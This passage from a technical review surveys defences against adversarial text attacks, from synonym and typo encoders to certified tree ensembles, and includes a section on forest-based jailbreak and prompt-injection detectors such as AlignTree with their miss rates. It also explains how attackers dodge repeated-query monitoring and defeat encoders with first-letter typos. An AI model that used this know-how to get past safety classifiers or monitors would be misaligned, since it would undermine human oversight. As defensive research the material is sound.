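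An attacker whose queries are limited can prepare texts on a substitute model and submit only the finished ones. The success of this method varies widely. Maheshwary and colleagues altered IMDB reviews to fool BERT and then gave them to a CNN, which labelled 85.0% correctly, compared with 89.2% of the original reviews. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, texts altered to fool BERT reduced a different model's accuracy from 84.0% to 38.5%. Kulynych and colleagues altered bot accounts to evade their logistic regression, and 74% of these also evaded an ensemble of decision trees trained on the same data. A query limit therefore protects a classifier more when the attacker's substitute is poor, but an operator cannot easily know how good that substitute is.

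**Detecting repeated queries** can expose most searches, because they submit many nearly identical texts. Deletion ranking on a 20-word sentence submits 20 copies, each missing a different word, and the synonym stage then sends dozens more that differ by one word. A service that compares new texts with recent ones from the same user could notice this and stop answering. The attacker would then have to spread the queries over many accounts, add unrelated texts between them, or use a method such as *LBA* that makes fewer queries. The defender has to store users' texts for a while and will sometimes suspect a person who is only revising a draft. Jin et al., Yoo et al. and Maheshwary et al. all attacked models that answered however similar the queries were, so their success rates don't reflect any protection that monitoring would add.

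## Merging words and embeddings into shared codes

Some defences merge typos, synonyms or similar vectors into shared codes so that an altered text gets the same code as the original. When this works, discretisation can protect a classifier better than hiding scores or limiting queries, which don't remove any of the misclassified texts an attacker could find.

### When merging removes an attack

Suppose a classifier first applies an encoder *α*, which maps a text to a code, and then a model *g*, which labels the code. By altering a text *x*, an attacker can reach the codes of all the texts in *B*(*x*), the set of allowed alterations. If they all have the same code and *g* labels it correctly, no attack within *B*(*x*) can succeed, whether it uses gradients, scores or verdicts. If they have several codes, *g* must label every one of them correctly. Robust accuracy is therefore

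$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{rob}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{z\in\alpha(B(x))}\mathbf{1}[g(z)=y]\Big]$$

where *α*(*B*(*x*)) is the set of reachable codes.

A classifier with many binned features will rarely have only one reachable code. Take a feature in a bin of width *w*, and let the attacker move it by up to *e* in either direction. The feature cannot leave its bin if it is at least *e* from both edges, which leaves a safe stretch of length *w* − 2*e*. If the feature is equally likely to be anywhere in the bin, it is safe with probability 1 − 2*e*/*w*. For *d* independent features, the chance that none of them can change bin is

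$$\left(1-\frac{2e}{w}\right)^{d}$$

as long as *e* is less than half of *w*. With *w* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.01, each feature is safe with probability 0.8. The chance that all are safe is about 0.33 for 5 features and about 2 in 10 billion for 100. To raise it to 90% for 100 features, the bins would have to be about 1,900 times as wide as the change, or 19 units wide. If the features range from 0 to 1, a single bin that wide covers the whole range and the feature tells the classifier nothing.

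Moving a feature into a different bin does not necessarily change the predicted label. On average, 20 of the 100 features are close enough to a bin edge to cross it, so the attacker can choose from about a million combinations of bins. The model *g* may label them all correctly, but the protection then comes from *g* rather than from the bins.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, especially for text, where an attacker cannot move each feature freely. Features that cluster in the middle of their bins are also much safer than evenly spread ones.

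### Robust Encodings

Jones and colleagues designed their typo-resistant encoder to limit the number of codes that typos can reach. It handles each word separately, grouping 100,000 common English words into clusters and replacing each word with the most common word in its cluster. A misspelling gets the code of the most common word it could have come from, and any other string gets a code for unknown words. BERT then learns to classify the encoded sentences.

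Giving every word the same code would make typos harmless, but it would also erase the difference between a good review and a bad one. Jones and colleagues call the first property stability, meaning that typos rarely change the code, and the second fidelity, meaning that different words keep different codes. For a clustering *C*, they measure the two as

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C)=-\sum_i\rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}(C)=-\sum_i\rho(w_i)\,\lVert\vec v_i-\vec\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

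Here *ρ*(*wᵢ*) is how often word *wᵢ* occurs, and |*B*_π(*wᵢ*)| is the number of codes that the word and its typos can produce. The vector **v**ᵢ has a 1 in the position for that word and zeros elsewhere, and **μ** is the average of these vectors over the word's cluster, weighted by frequency. Both measures are negative, and values closer to zero are better. The clustering should make a weighted sum of them as large as possible:

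$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C)$$

The algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster, repeatedly makes the merger that raises Φ most, and stops when no merger would raise it. Jones and colleagues set *γ* to 0.3, which gave the best robust accuracy on a development set of film-review sentences.

For example, "aet" could be a typo of "at" or "abet", and "abeut" could be a typo of "abet" or "about". Suppose "at" and "about" each make up 1% of ordinary text and "abet" makes up 0.01%. Before any merger, "abet" and its typos can produce three codes. Merging "abet" with "at" removes one of them, which raises stability by 0.0001 and lowers fidelity by about 0.0002. After weighting, this is a very small gain, so the algorithm merges them. Adding "about" to the cluster would raise stability by another 0.0001 but lower fidelity by about 0.01, because the classifier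 could no longer tell two common words apart. The algorithm therefore leaves "about" separate, and an attacker can still change the code of "abet" in the few sentences that contain it.

Jones and colleagues could compute robust accuracy exactly because most sentences have few reachable encodings. If one word has three reachable codes, another has two and the rest have one each, there are six combinations to test. Jones and colleagues' rules allow an average of 10⁹⁷ altered versions of a sentence in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. But 66% of these sentences have only one reachable encoding, as do 25% of the examples in RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Jones and colleagues counted the attack as successful on the 0.009% of examples that had more than 10,000 encodings.

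These are the averages over six sentence-classification tasks:

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a beam search for typos | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | Not computable |
| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | Not computable |
| Codes chosen for stability alone, then BERT | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Codes balancing stability and fidelity, then BERT | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

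The typo corrector is also meant to map misspellings back to a single word, but it sometimes picks the wrong word, and an attacker can search for typos that cause these errors.

The codes reduce clean accuracy by about 10 percentage points, though the loss varies by task. On SST-2, clean accuracy is 83.1% and robust accuracy is 80.7%. On RTE, which has two possible answers, clean accuracy is 59.2% and robust accuracy is 49.8%, no better than guessing.

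Jones and colleagues also tested an attack that only rearranges the inner letters of a word, as in "peabreuottin" for "perturbation". A code made from the first letter, the sorted inner letters and the last letter does not change under this attack, so robust accuracy equalled clean accuracy, at 81.4%. The same kind of attack reduced ordinary BERT to 15.7%. The 5-point loss in clean accuracy comes from words that now share a code, such as "form" and "from".

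All these guarantees assume that the attacker leaves the first and last letters of each word alone. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) tested the defence with the Charmer attack, which succeeded 100% of the time once it could change those letters too. This is probably because a string such as "iserable" does not match any listed word under the original typo rules. The encoder then treats it as unknown, so an attacker can effectively delete any word by misspelling its first letter. The restriction comes from studies suggesting that people read words easily if the outer letters are correct. But readers can often understand a sentence even if one word is hard to recognise, so an attacker has little reason to respect the restriction.

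### Synonym Encoding

Jones and colleagues write that their framework extends easily to synonyms. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, take a similar approach but use a simpler rule to form the clusters. They use counter-fitted GloVe vectors, word embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A word's synonyms are those of its ten nearest neighbours that lie within a distance of 0.5.

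The algorithm goes through the dictionary from the most common word to the rarest and skips any word that already has a code. Otherwise, it does the following:

1. If any of the word's synonyms has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one.
2. If none has a code, the word becomes its own code.
3. The word then passes its code to all its synonyms that do not have one yet.

Suppose "great", "good", "decent", "passable" and "mediocre" lie in a line, each 0.4 from the next. "Good" is processed first and shares its code with "great" and "decent". If "mediocre" is processed next, it gets a new code and shares it with "passable". An attacker can still change the code by replacing "decent" with "passable". If "passable" had been processed before "mediocre", it would have taken the code of "decent" and shared it with "mediocre". All five words would then have the same code, so the classifier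 could not distinguish a "great" film from a "mediocre" one.

The order therefore affects both robustness and meaning. Wang and colleagues found that processing words from common to rare made their classifiers more robust than a random order did, with little effect on clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack rose as the maximum distance increased to 0.5 and then fell, which they attribute to clusters that contained words with different meanings.

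### Interval bound propagation

Wang and colleagues compared their encoder with interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) adapted from image classifiers to text. IBP calculates a range that must contain the classifier's score for every allowed combination of synonyms, without merging any words. It certifies the text if the whole range is on the correct side of the threshold.

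For each word, IBP finds the smallest and largest value of every embedding coordinate among the allowed substitutes. It then carries these ranges through the network. If a unit computes *z* = *b* + Σ*wⱼxⱼ* and each *xⱼ* lies between a lower end and an upper end, the lowest possible value of *z* is

$$\underline z=b+\sum_{w_j>0}w_j\,\underline x_j+\sum_{w_j<0}w_j\,\overline x_j$$

The highest possible value uses the opposite ends. For a function that always increases, such as the sigmoid, IBP only has to apply the function to both ends of the range. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* adds rules for multiplication and softmax, which are needed for attention layers and for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time.

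Suppose a positive one-word review can use any of three synonyms, whose embeddings (*u*, *v*) are (0.8, 0.3), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.1). The classifier computes the logit 2*u* − 3*v* − 0.5 and labels the review positive if the logit is above zero. The logits are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the classifier is correct for all three synonyms. But IBP uses only the ranges of *u* (0.6 to 0.8) and *v* (0.1 to 0.3). It combines the lowest *u* with the highest *v* to get a lower bound of −0.2, so it cannot certify the review, even though no synonym has that embedding.

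The share of texts that IBP certifies is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. To make this bound useful, developers train the classifier to do well at the worst end of each range, which lowers clean accuracy. Deep networks are even harder to certify because the ranges widen from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no result for IBP with BERT because the bounds become too loose to use.

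### Synonym Encoding under attack

Wang and colleagues tested the defences with a greedy search, PWWS and a genetic algorithm. These are the results for an LSTM that classifies IMDB film reviews:

| Training or defence | Clean accuracy | Greedy search | PWWS | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.3% | 8.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 21.1% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
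| IBP | 79.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Synonym Encoding | 86.8% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 77.0% |

Synonym Encoding raised accuracy under PWWS from 2.2% to 77.3% and lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point. With BERT, accuracy was 89.5% without an attack and 89.3% under each of the three attacks. Adversarial training helped much less, but Wang and colleagues could generate adversarial examples for only 10% of the training set.

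The advantage over IBP is less clear. Each attack was tested on 200 sampled reviews, so figures near 75% have a margin of error of about 6 points. With a convolutional network instead of the LSTM, IBP did slightly better under two of the attacks, with 72.5% against 66.4% under greedy search. IBP can also certify individual reviews, while Wang and colleagues report only attack accuracies for their encoder.

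In principle, a tester could compute exact robust accuracy for Synonym Encoding in the same way as for Robust Encodings. Long reviews make this harder, because a review with 20 words that can each reach two codes has about a million encodings. Even without that calculation, the gain cannot come entirely from gradient masking, because none of the three attacks uses gradients. The classifier behind the encoder also still gives a graded score, which the attacks can use to guide their search whenever a swap changes a code.

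### Where the synonyms come from

The more serious weakness is that the attacks and the defences used the same source of synonyms. Wang and colleagues drew the synonyms for every method from the counter-fitted GloVe vectors to make the comparison fair, so the attacks mostly tried swaps that the encoder had been built to cancel. This is a reasonable test of whether the encoder cancels those swaps, but it does not measure how well the classifier resists attacks that draw synonyms from another source.

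Other attacks propose quite different words. According to Hauser and colleagues, BERT-Attack and BAE get their candidates from a language model that predicts which words could fill a gap in the sentence. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists 30 substitutes for the word "sets" from each of several sources. The list from the counter-fitted vectors includes "defines", "establishes" and "gambling". BERT's list for filling the gap includes "announced", "predicted" and "google", and shares no words with the counter-fitted list. When BERT's input includes the original word, its list shares only "determines", "set" and "establishes" with the counter-fitted list.

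Many of these words are not synonyms, so a swap that fools the classifier may also change the correct answer. An encoder should not be expected to merge "sets" with "google". But valid substitutes would also keep separate codes if the counter-fitted vectors place them far apart or do not include them.

Even an attacker who uses the same vectors can consider more distant words than the encoder does. TextFooler considers the 50 nearest words, while the encoder considers ten. TextFooler also accepts a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, which for vectors of length 1 corresponds to a distance of 1, twice the encoder's limit. Some of the extra words will share a code with the original word through a chain of synonyms, but others will not.

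Paraphrases are harder to handle. Wang and colleagues define a text's neighbours as versions that replace individual words with synonyms, and explicitly exclude rephrased sentences. An encoder that works word by word cannot give "The film held my attention" and "I was never bored" the same code, because they have almost no words in common. Jones and colleagues also describe inserted sentences and changes of syntax as harder to combine with their method. Wang and colleagues' news classifiers correctly labelled about 90% of adversarial examples made against other models, but those examples used synonyms from the same vectors.

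They also address the opposite concern, that merging words destroys distinctions that matter. When they replaced 10% of the words in news items with random words, the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional classifier fell by only 2.4%. This is somewhat reassuring for news topics, because an article about sport contains many words that reveal its subject. A classifier whose output depends on one or two words could lose much more accuracy if the encoder merged them with harmless words.

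### Why pixel codebooks work on simple images

Just as these encoders replace words with shared codes, a codebook replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a list. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, examined the simplest version, which replaces each pixel of an image separately. They wanted the entries to be far apart, so that small changes would not move a pixel to another entry, but also representative enough for a classifier to recognise the image.

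Handwritten digits from MNIST satisfy both requirements, because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white. With a threshold at 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.3 can flip only pixels with values between 0.2 and 0.8. If pixel values were evenly spread, the attacker could flip about 470 of the 784 pixels. Chen and colleagues estimate that only 47 can be flipped in the median image. Rounding to two levels raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.39%, or to 80.91% after retraining on the rounded images. The attack was BPDA, so the gain is not simply due to a missing gradient.

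The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 gave very different results. The table shows results for ordinary classifiers retrained on the rounded images. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Levels per colour | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% (ordinary PGD) |
| 32 | 94.81% | 6.10% |
| 16 | 94.22% | 13.84% |
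| 8 | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| 2 | 80.38% | 46.44% |

Fewer levels gave more protection but lowered clean accuracy. With two levels, a colour value can flip only if it is within 2 of the threshold. If the values were evenly spread, this would apply to about 48 of the 3,072 values in an image. Each flip moves a value from one end of the scale to the other, a far larger change than the attacker could make without the rounding.

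Chen and colleagues then chose the codebook to fit the data, which did not help much. With five colours selected from common pixels, clean accuracy was 79.90% and accuracy under attack was 46.00%, almost the same as with two fixed levels per colour. On a classifier already trained adversarially, with changes of up to 8, accuracy under attack was 45.50% without rounding and at most 47.20% with fixed levels.

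Chen and colleagues explain the failure with an imaginary one-pixel image whose range of values is split into many narrow intervals that alternate between two classes. If the codebook has few entries, images from both classes share a code, so no classifier can label them all correctly. If it has enough entries to separate the classes, the entries are so close together that a small change moves the pixel from one to the next. They argue that ordinary image classifiers have similarly fragmented boundaries, and that the pixels in CIFAR-10 do not form separate clusters that a codebook could use. They conclude that pixel discretisation is unlikely to make a fragile classifier robust except on the simplest datasets.

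The same analysis yields a certificate for individual images. If a pixel **x** has nearest entry **c**\* and the attacker can move it by at most *ε*, the pixel can only end up at an entry **c** for which

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}\rVert<\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}^*\rVert+2\varepsilon$$

This is because the change can move the pixel at most *ε* closer to **c** and at most *ε* further from **c**\*. If the classifier is correct for every combination of reachable entries, the image is safe from any attack of that size. Chen and colleagues certified 96.43% of the MNIST test images for changes of up to 0.1, but only 4.31% for changes of up to 0.3, because nearly all the other images had too many combinations to check. An adversarially trained classifier with the same kind of codebook kept about 97% accuracy under BPDA with changes of up to 0.3, so its robust accuracy at that size could be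 almost anywhere between 4.31% and 97%.

### Codebooks for patches and radio signals

Later work has used codebooks for larger pieces of the input. In *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, Dong and Mao (2023) divide an image into small patches, add random noise, and group the patches into clusters. They replace each patch with a cluster centre, so every image has its own codebook. They reason that patches have more structure than single pixels, so a small change should disturb the centres less.

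On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8, Dong and Mao's best version kept 68.04% accuracy under PGD. An earlier method that clustered single pixels kept 19.77%, and the best of three adversarially trained networks kept 58.65%. With changes of up to 16, the new defence still kept 62.04%, while none of the adversarially trained networks kept more than 32.19%. Such a slow decline is unusual when the underlying classifier had only ordinary training. Random noise and clustering both interfere with gradients, so these results need confirmation from attacks designed to get around both. Dong and Mao also give a theoretical guarantee, which applies when the noise makes the quantised versions of the original and altered images sufficiently similar, but they estimate that similarity numerically rather than proving it for each image.

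Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, place the codebook inside the classifier, which identifies which of six methods a radio transmitter used to encode data in a signal. The network turns the signal into 64 vectors, replaces each with one of 128 codebook entries, and classifies the result. Training penalises the network for passing on information that the task does not need.

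On unaltered signals, the quantised classifier was 99.47% accurate, compared with 100% for the same network without a codebook. Under PGD with changes of up to 0.1, it kept about 90% accuracy and the ordinary network about 33%. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic report only PGD and its one-step version, FGSM, and do not explain how the attacks' gradients passed through the codebook. The network also chooses codebook entries at random, with closer entries more likely, so its gradients are stochastic. Without a gradient-free attack for comparison, the 90% could reflect either altered signals that stayed in correctly classified cells or gradients too unreliable to guide the attack.

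They also tried a separate autoencoder with a codebook, which cleans the signal before it reaches an ordinary classifier. It protected the classifier slightly better than the built-in codebook did, even though attacks changed more of its codes. The number of changed codes is therefore not enough to predict robustness, since some changes don't affect the classifier's output. The attacks on this version seem to have targeted the ordinary classifier without the autoencoder, in which case an attacker who knew about the autoencoder might do better.

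Comparable tests of learned codebooks on text classifiers are hard to find, and the results for images and radio signals may not carry over. PGD changes each number in a signal slightly, while a word swap replaces a whole embedding. In a network such as BERT, the layers then spread the effect to the vectors of all the other words. If a swap in a 200-word review had an independent 1% chance of changing the code at each position, there would be only a 13% chance that every code stayed the same. A codebook placed directly after the embedding table would avoid this spread, but it would work much like Synonym Encoding and depend on the embedding table to place synonyms close together.

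## Guarantees for tree ensembles and smoothed classifiers

A decision tree divides its input more simply than a codebook does. Each test compares one number with a threshold, so the inputs that reach a leaf form a box, with a range of allowed values for every feature tested on the path to that leaf. A random forest averages many trees trained on random samples of the data, while a boosted ensemble adds up trees that are each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In both, the boxes from different trees overlap to form smaller boxes, and the score is constant inside each of these.

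When a tree ensemble takes the numbers in a text's embedding as features, its thresholds divide the embedding space into boxes, and the score is constant within each box. The gradient there is zero, but anyone who has the model can use its stored thresholds to calculate how far the embedding is from each face of its box. They can therefore prove, without relying on an attack, that no change to the embedding below a certain size alters the verdict.

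### Forests as jailbreak detectors

Several detectors are forests trained on embeddings from ready-made models. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, collected 467,057 prompts, of which 23.5% tried to override a developer's instructions. With OpenAI's embeddings, a random forest had an AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.726 for XGBoost and 0.637 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The forest's F1 of 0.867 is probably an average that includes the harmless majority, because precision and recall that high on the malicious prompts alone would imply an AUC of at least 0.83.

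In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) tested their detectors on three datasets. Their best forest had 100 trees, each with up to 20 levels of tests.

| Test data | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of their own data | 0.833 | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| JailbreakHub | 0.960 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
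| ToxicChat | 0.283 | 0.2% | 81.3% |

Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three. However, they credit JailbreakHub and most of their training data to the same 2024 paper, so the forest may have trained on some of JailbreakHub's prompts. On ToxicChat, which contains real queries to a chatbot, the forest missed four in five jailbreaks.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences, including a forest trained on the individual words and punctuation marks in a prompt, without embeddings. The forest caught 61.8% of malicious prompts from the datasets it had trained on, but only 39.6% of those from new datasets. DeBERTa, a neural text model, fell only from 96.3% to 91.0%. The forest's precision on the new data implies about two false alarms among 10,327 harmless prompts, so its threshold was very strict. Its AUC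 on the same data was 0.951, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many more attacks.

### AlignTree

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, train a forest on the activations that a language model computes while reading a prompt. The detector uses two kinds of signal:

1. The first measures how close the model is to refusing. Goren and colleagues subtract the model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, for various layers and token positions. They keep the direction that does most to stop refusals when they remove it from the model and to cause refusals when they add it. Each layer's activation at the last token then gives one number, its length along that direction.
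2. The second comes from support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. Goren and colleagues train one for every layer at each of eight token positions and keep the most accurate, half as many as the model has layers. Each one outputs a probability that the prompt is harmful.

A model with 32 layers therefore gives 48 features. The forest has 50 trees, each with at most six levels of tests. Goren and colleagues choose its threshold to favour precision. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, first without AlignTree and then with it.

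| Language model | MalwareGen | PromptInject | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91 → 4 | 50 → 41 | 51 → 6 | 48 → 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 → 5 | 43 → 18 | 14 → 9 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 31 → 29 | 54 → 55 | 36 → 13 | 16 → 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 → 10 | 50 → 40 | 36 → 10 | 6 → 1 |

The forest had trained on other prompts from PAIR and AutoDAN, two automated jailbreak methods, and it helped more consistently against those methods than against MalwareGen and PromptInject, which were not in its training data. AlignTree did not make these models refuse more harmless prompts, but those prompts were quiz questions about science and everyday life, which are easy to tell apart from attacks.

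Both signals mattered on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model. With the refusal direction alone, 89% of MalwareGen prompts succeeded, compared with 33% for the support vector machines alone. On Gemma-3-12B, support vector machines with linear boundaries worked slightly better than those with curved ones.

Goren and colleagues also ran an attack that optimised 39 prompts using access to each of three language models. None succeeded against AlignTree, but only four or five succeeded against each model without a defence. The attack also optimised the prompts to defeat the language model, not the forest. The test is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who knows the forest's thresholds.

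### The smallest change that flips a verdict

A sport classifier with two trees is small enough to check by hand. It uses two numbers from a text's embedding, *u* and *v*. Tree A returns 2 if *u* is at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise. Tree B returns −1 if *u* is at least 0.7. Below that, it returns 2 if *v* is at least 0.3 and −1 otherwise. The classifier adds the two results and flags the text if the total is positive.

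| | *v* below 0.3 | *v* at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| *u* below 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| *u* from 0.5 to below 0.7 | 1 | 4 |
| *u* at least 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

A text with *u* = 0.62 and *v* = 0.45 has a score of 4. Only the top-left box has a negative score, so an attacker must move the text there to flip the verdict, which means lowering both *u* (by just over 0.12) and *v* (by just over 0.15). If the attacker can change each number by at most 0.15, no attack can flip the verdict.

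The calculation needs only the distance to each box with the wrong label, so the zero gradient does not matter. But the number of boxes grows very quickly, and 48 features with ten thresholds each would give about 10⁵⁰ boxes.

### Exact verification by integer programming

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turn the search into a mixed-integer linear programme, which has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can rule out many combinations at once, so the method avoids listing the boxes.

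In the sport example, let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ equal 1 if *u* < 0.5, *u* < 0.7 and *v* < 0.3 respectively, and 0 otherwise. The variables *a*₁ and *a*₂ stand for tree A's leaves, in order of increasing *u*. Tree B's leaves are *b*₁ for *u* ≥ 0.7, *b*₂ for low *u* and low *v*, and *b*₃ for low *u* and high *v*. A leaf variable is 1 if the altered text reaches that leaf. The smallest number of features that an attacker must change is the solution to

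$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & p_1+(1-p_2)+p_3\\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_1\le p_2\\
& a_1=p_1,\qquad a_2=1-p_1\\
& b_1=1-p_2,\qquad b_1+b_2+b_3=1,\qquad b_2\le p_3\le 1-b_3\\
& -a_1+2a_2-b_1-b_2+2b_3\le 0
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint encodes the fact that any number below 0.5 is also below 0.7. The next two lines make the leaves agree with the tests, and the last requires a total that no longer triggers a flag. The solution sets all three tests to 1, which changes two features. Weighting the tests by distance would minimise the size of the change instead of the number of features changed.

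Kantchelian and colleagues measured how much an image had to change to fool classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 images that every classifier labelled correctly. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees had a test error of 0.25% and a forest of 80 trees had 0.20%, but these two took the smallest changes to fool under all four measures of distance. Linear classifiers with an error of 1.5% were harder to fool.

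The solver can take a very long time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether an ensemble has any input with a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every ensemble. They also trained a boosted ensemble on over 11 million altered images, each with up to 28 changed pixels, and the solver was still running on this ensemble after a day. The best attacks they could find needed more changed pixels than before this training but smaller total changes, so training against one kind of attack had made others easier.

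Later methods are faster. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, show that checking a single tree takes time proportional to its size. For an ensemble, their algorithm looks for sets of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes all overlap. It can stop early and still give a valid lower bound on the smallest adversarial change. On ten datasets, it was hundreds of times faster than integer programming.

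An accurate tree ensemble can still get a poor verification result. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), a forest of 20 trees that predicts vehicle collisions was 90.4% accurate, but the verifier could confirm only 48.9% of the test examples as safe against changes of 5%. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) reports that confident predictions are not necessarily safer, and that ensembles of shallow trees tend to be more robust than ensembles of deep trees with similar accuracy.

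All these percentages also depend on the test examples. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds an analysis of the trees that doesn't depend on the test data. It identifies regions where no allowed change can alter the prediction.

### Training trees for the worst case

Ordinary training often puts thresholds close to the training examples. If the nearest sport text has *u* = 0.62 and the nearest other text has *u* = 0.40, any threshold between them classifies both correctly, but one at 0.61 leaves the sport text almost no margin. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposes scoring each possible threshold by its worst case when an attacker can move nearby examples across it. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, add a setting for the share of inputs that attackers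 will alter, so a developer who expects few attacks can give up less accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train on a guaranteed bound. For an ensemble of stumps, which are trees with a single test, they can compute the worst case exactly. Each stump reads one feature, so the attacker's best change to that feature does not depend on the others. For deeper trees, they find the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree and add up the results:

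$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} yF(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_{t}\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} yf_t(x+\delta)$$

Here *f*ₜ is one tree, *F* is the sum of all the trees, *y* is the correct label (1 or −1), and the attacker may change each feature by up to *ε*. If the right-hand side is positive, no allowed change can flip the prediction.

The bound can be too cautious because it is calculated as if the attacker could make a different change for each tree. In the sport example with *ε* = 0.13, lowering *u* takes tree A to −1 and raising *u* takes tree B to −1, so the bound is −2. But *u* cannot be below 0.5 and above 0.7 at once, and the lowest score within reach is 1. The bound certifies the text only for changes of up to 0.12, while the exact limit is 0.15.

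Each new tree in training minimises the loss that this bound implies. Andriushchenko and Hein then computed exact robust accuracy with integer programming. These are the results for boosted trees with four levels of tests:

| Dataset | Largest change | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, worst-case thresholds | Robust accuracy, trained on the bound | Clean accuracy, trained on the bound |
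|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3% | 19.0% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3% | 44.8% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 99.6% | 10.4% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 96.2% | 99.3% |

The bound alone guaranteed 95.9% for the digits, very close to the exact 96.2%. It guaranteed nothing for the ordinary ensemble, so it works well mainly on trees trained with it. The thresholds partly explain the gain. More than 80% of the pixels are fully black or white, so a small change can push them across a threshold near 0 or 1. Ordinary training often put thresholds there, while training on the bound put almost all of them between 0.3 and 0.7.

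The gains are smaller on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the best ensemble had a clean accuracy of 41.5% and a guaranteed accuracy of 25.3% for changes of up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Andriushchenko and Hein say their methods are mainly suitable for tables of numbers.

### From embeddings back to text

A guarantee about an embedding does not automatically apply to the text. If *E* is the embedding model and the verifier certifies changes of up to *r* in every coordinate, the guarantee covers the attacker's texts only if

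$$\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}\lVert E(\tilde x)-E(x)\rVert_\infty\le r$$

where *B*(*x*) is again the set of allowed texts. Suppose a forest reads 768 coordinates and *r* is 0.02. Replacing "striker" with "forward" changes most of the coordinates at once. If a single one moves by 0.03, the new text is outside the certified region and the guarantee no longer applies.

Averaging a text's word vectors, the simplest way to embed it, reduces the effect of each word swap. If two synonyms are 0.5 apart, swapping one for the other in a ten-word sentence moves the average by 0.05. But an attacker who replaces all ten words with synonyms at that distance can move it by up to 0.5. With a neural embedding model, even one swap can have a large effect.

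Failing to certify a text in embedding space doesn't prove that an attacker can evade the classifier, because the change that flips the verdict may produce an embedding that doesn't correspond to any rewording of the text.

Forests trained directly on word counts, like the one in the benchmark by Zizzo and colleagues, avoid much of this problem. Replacing one word lowers one count and raises another, so it changes at most two features. If integer programming shows that an attacker must change at least five features, evasion takes at least three replacements. This guarantee applies to any replacement words, not just listed synonyms. Zizzo and colleagues did not run this calculation, and ordinary forests might give very small guarantees.

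### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for classifiers that are too complicated to verify directly. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation *σ* in each coordinate, a base classifier *f* becomes the smoothed classifier

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

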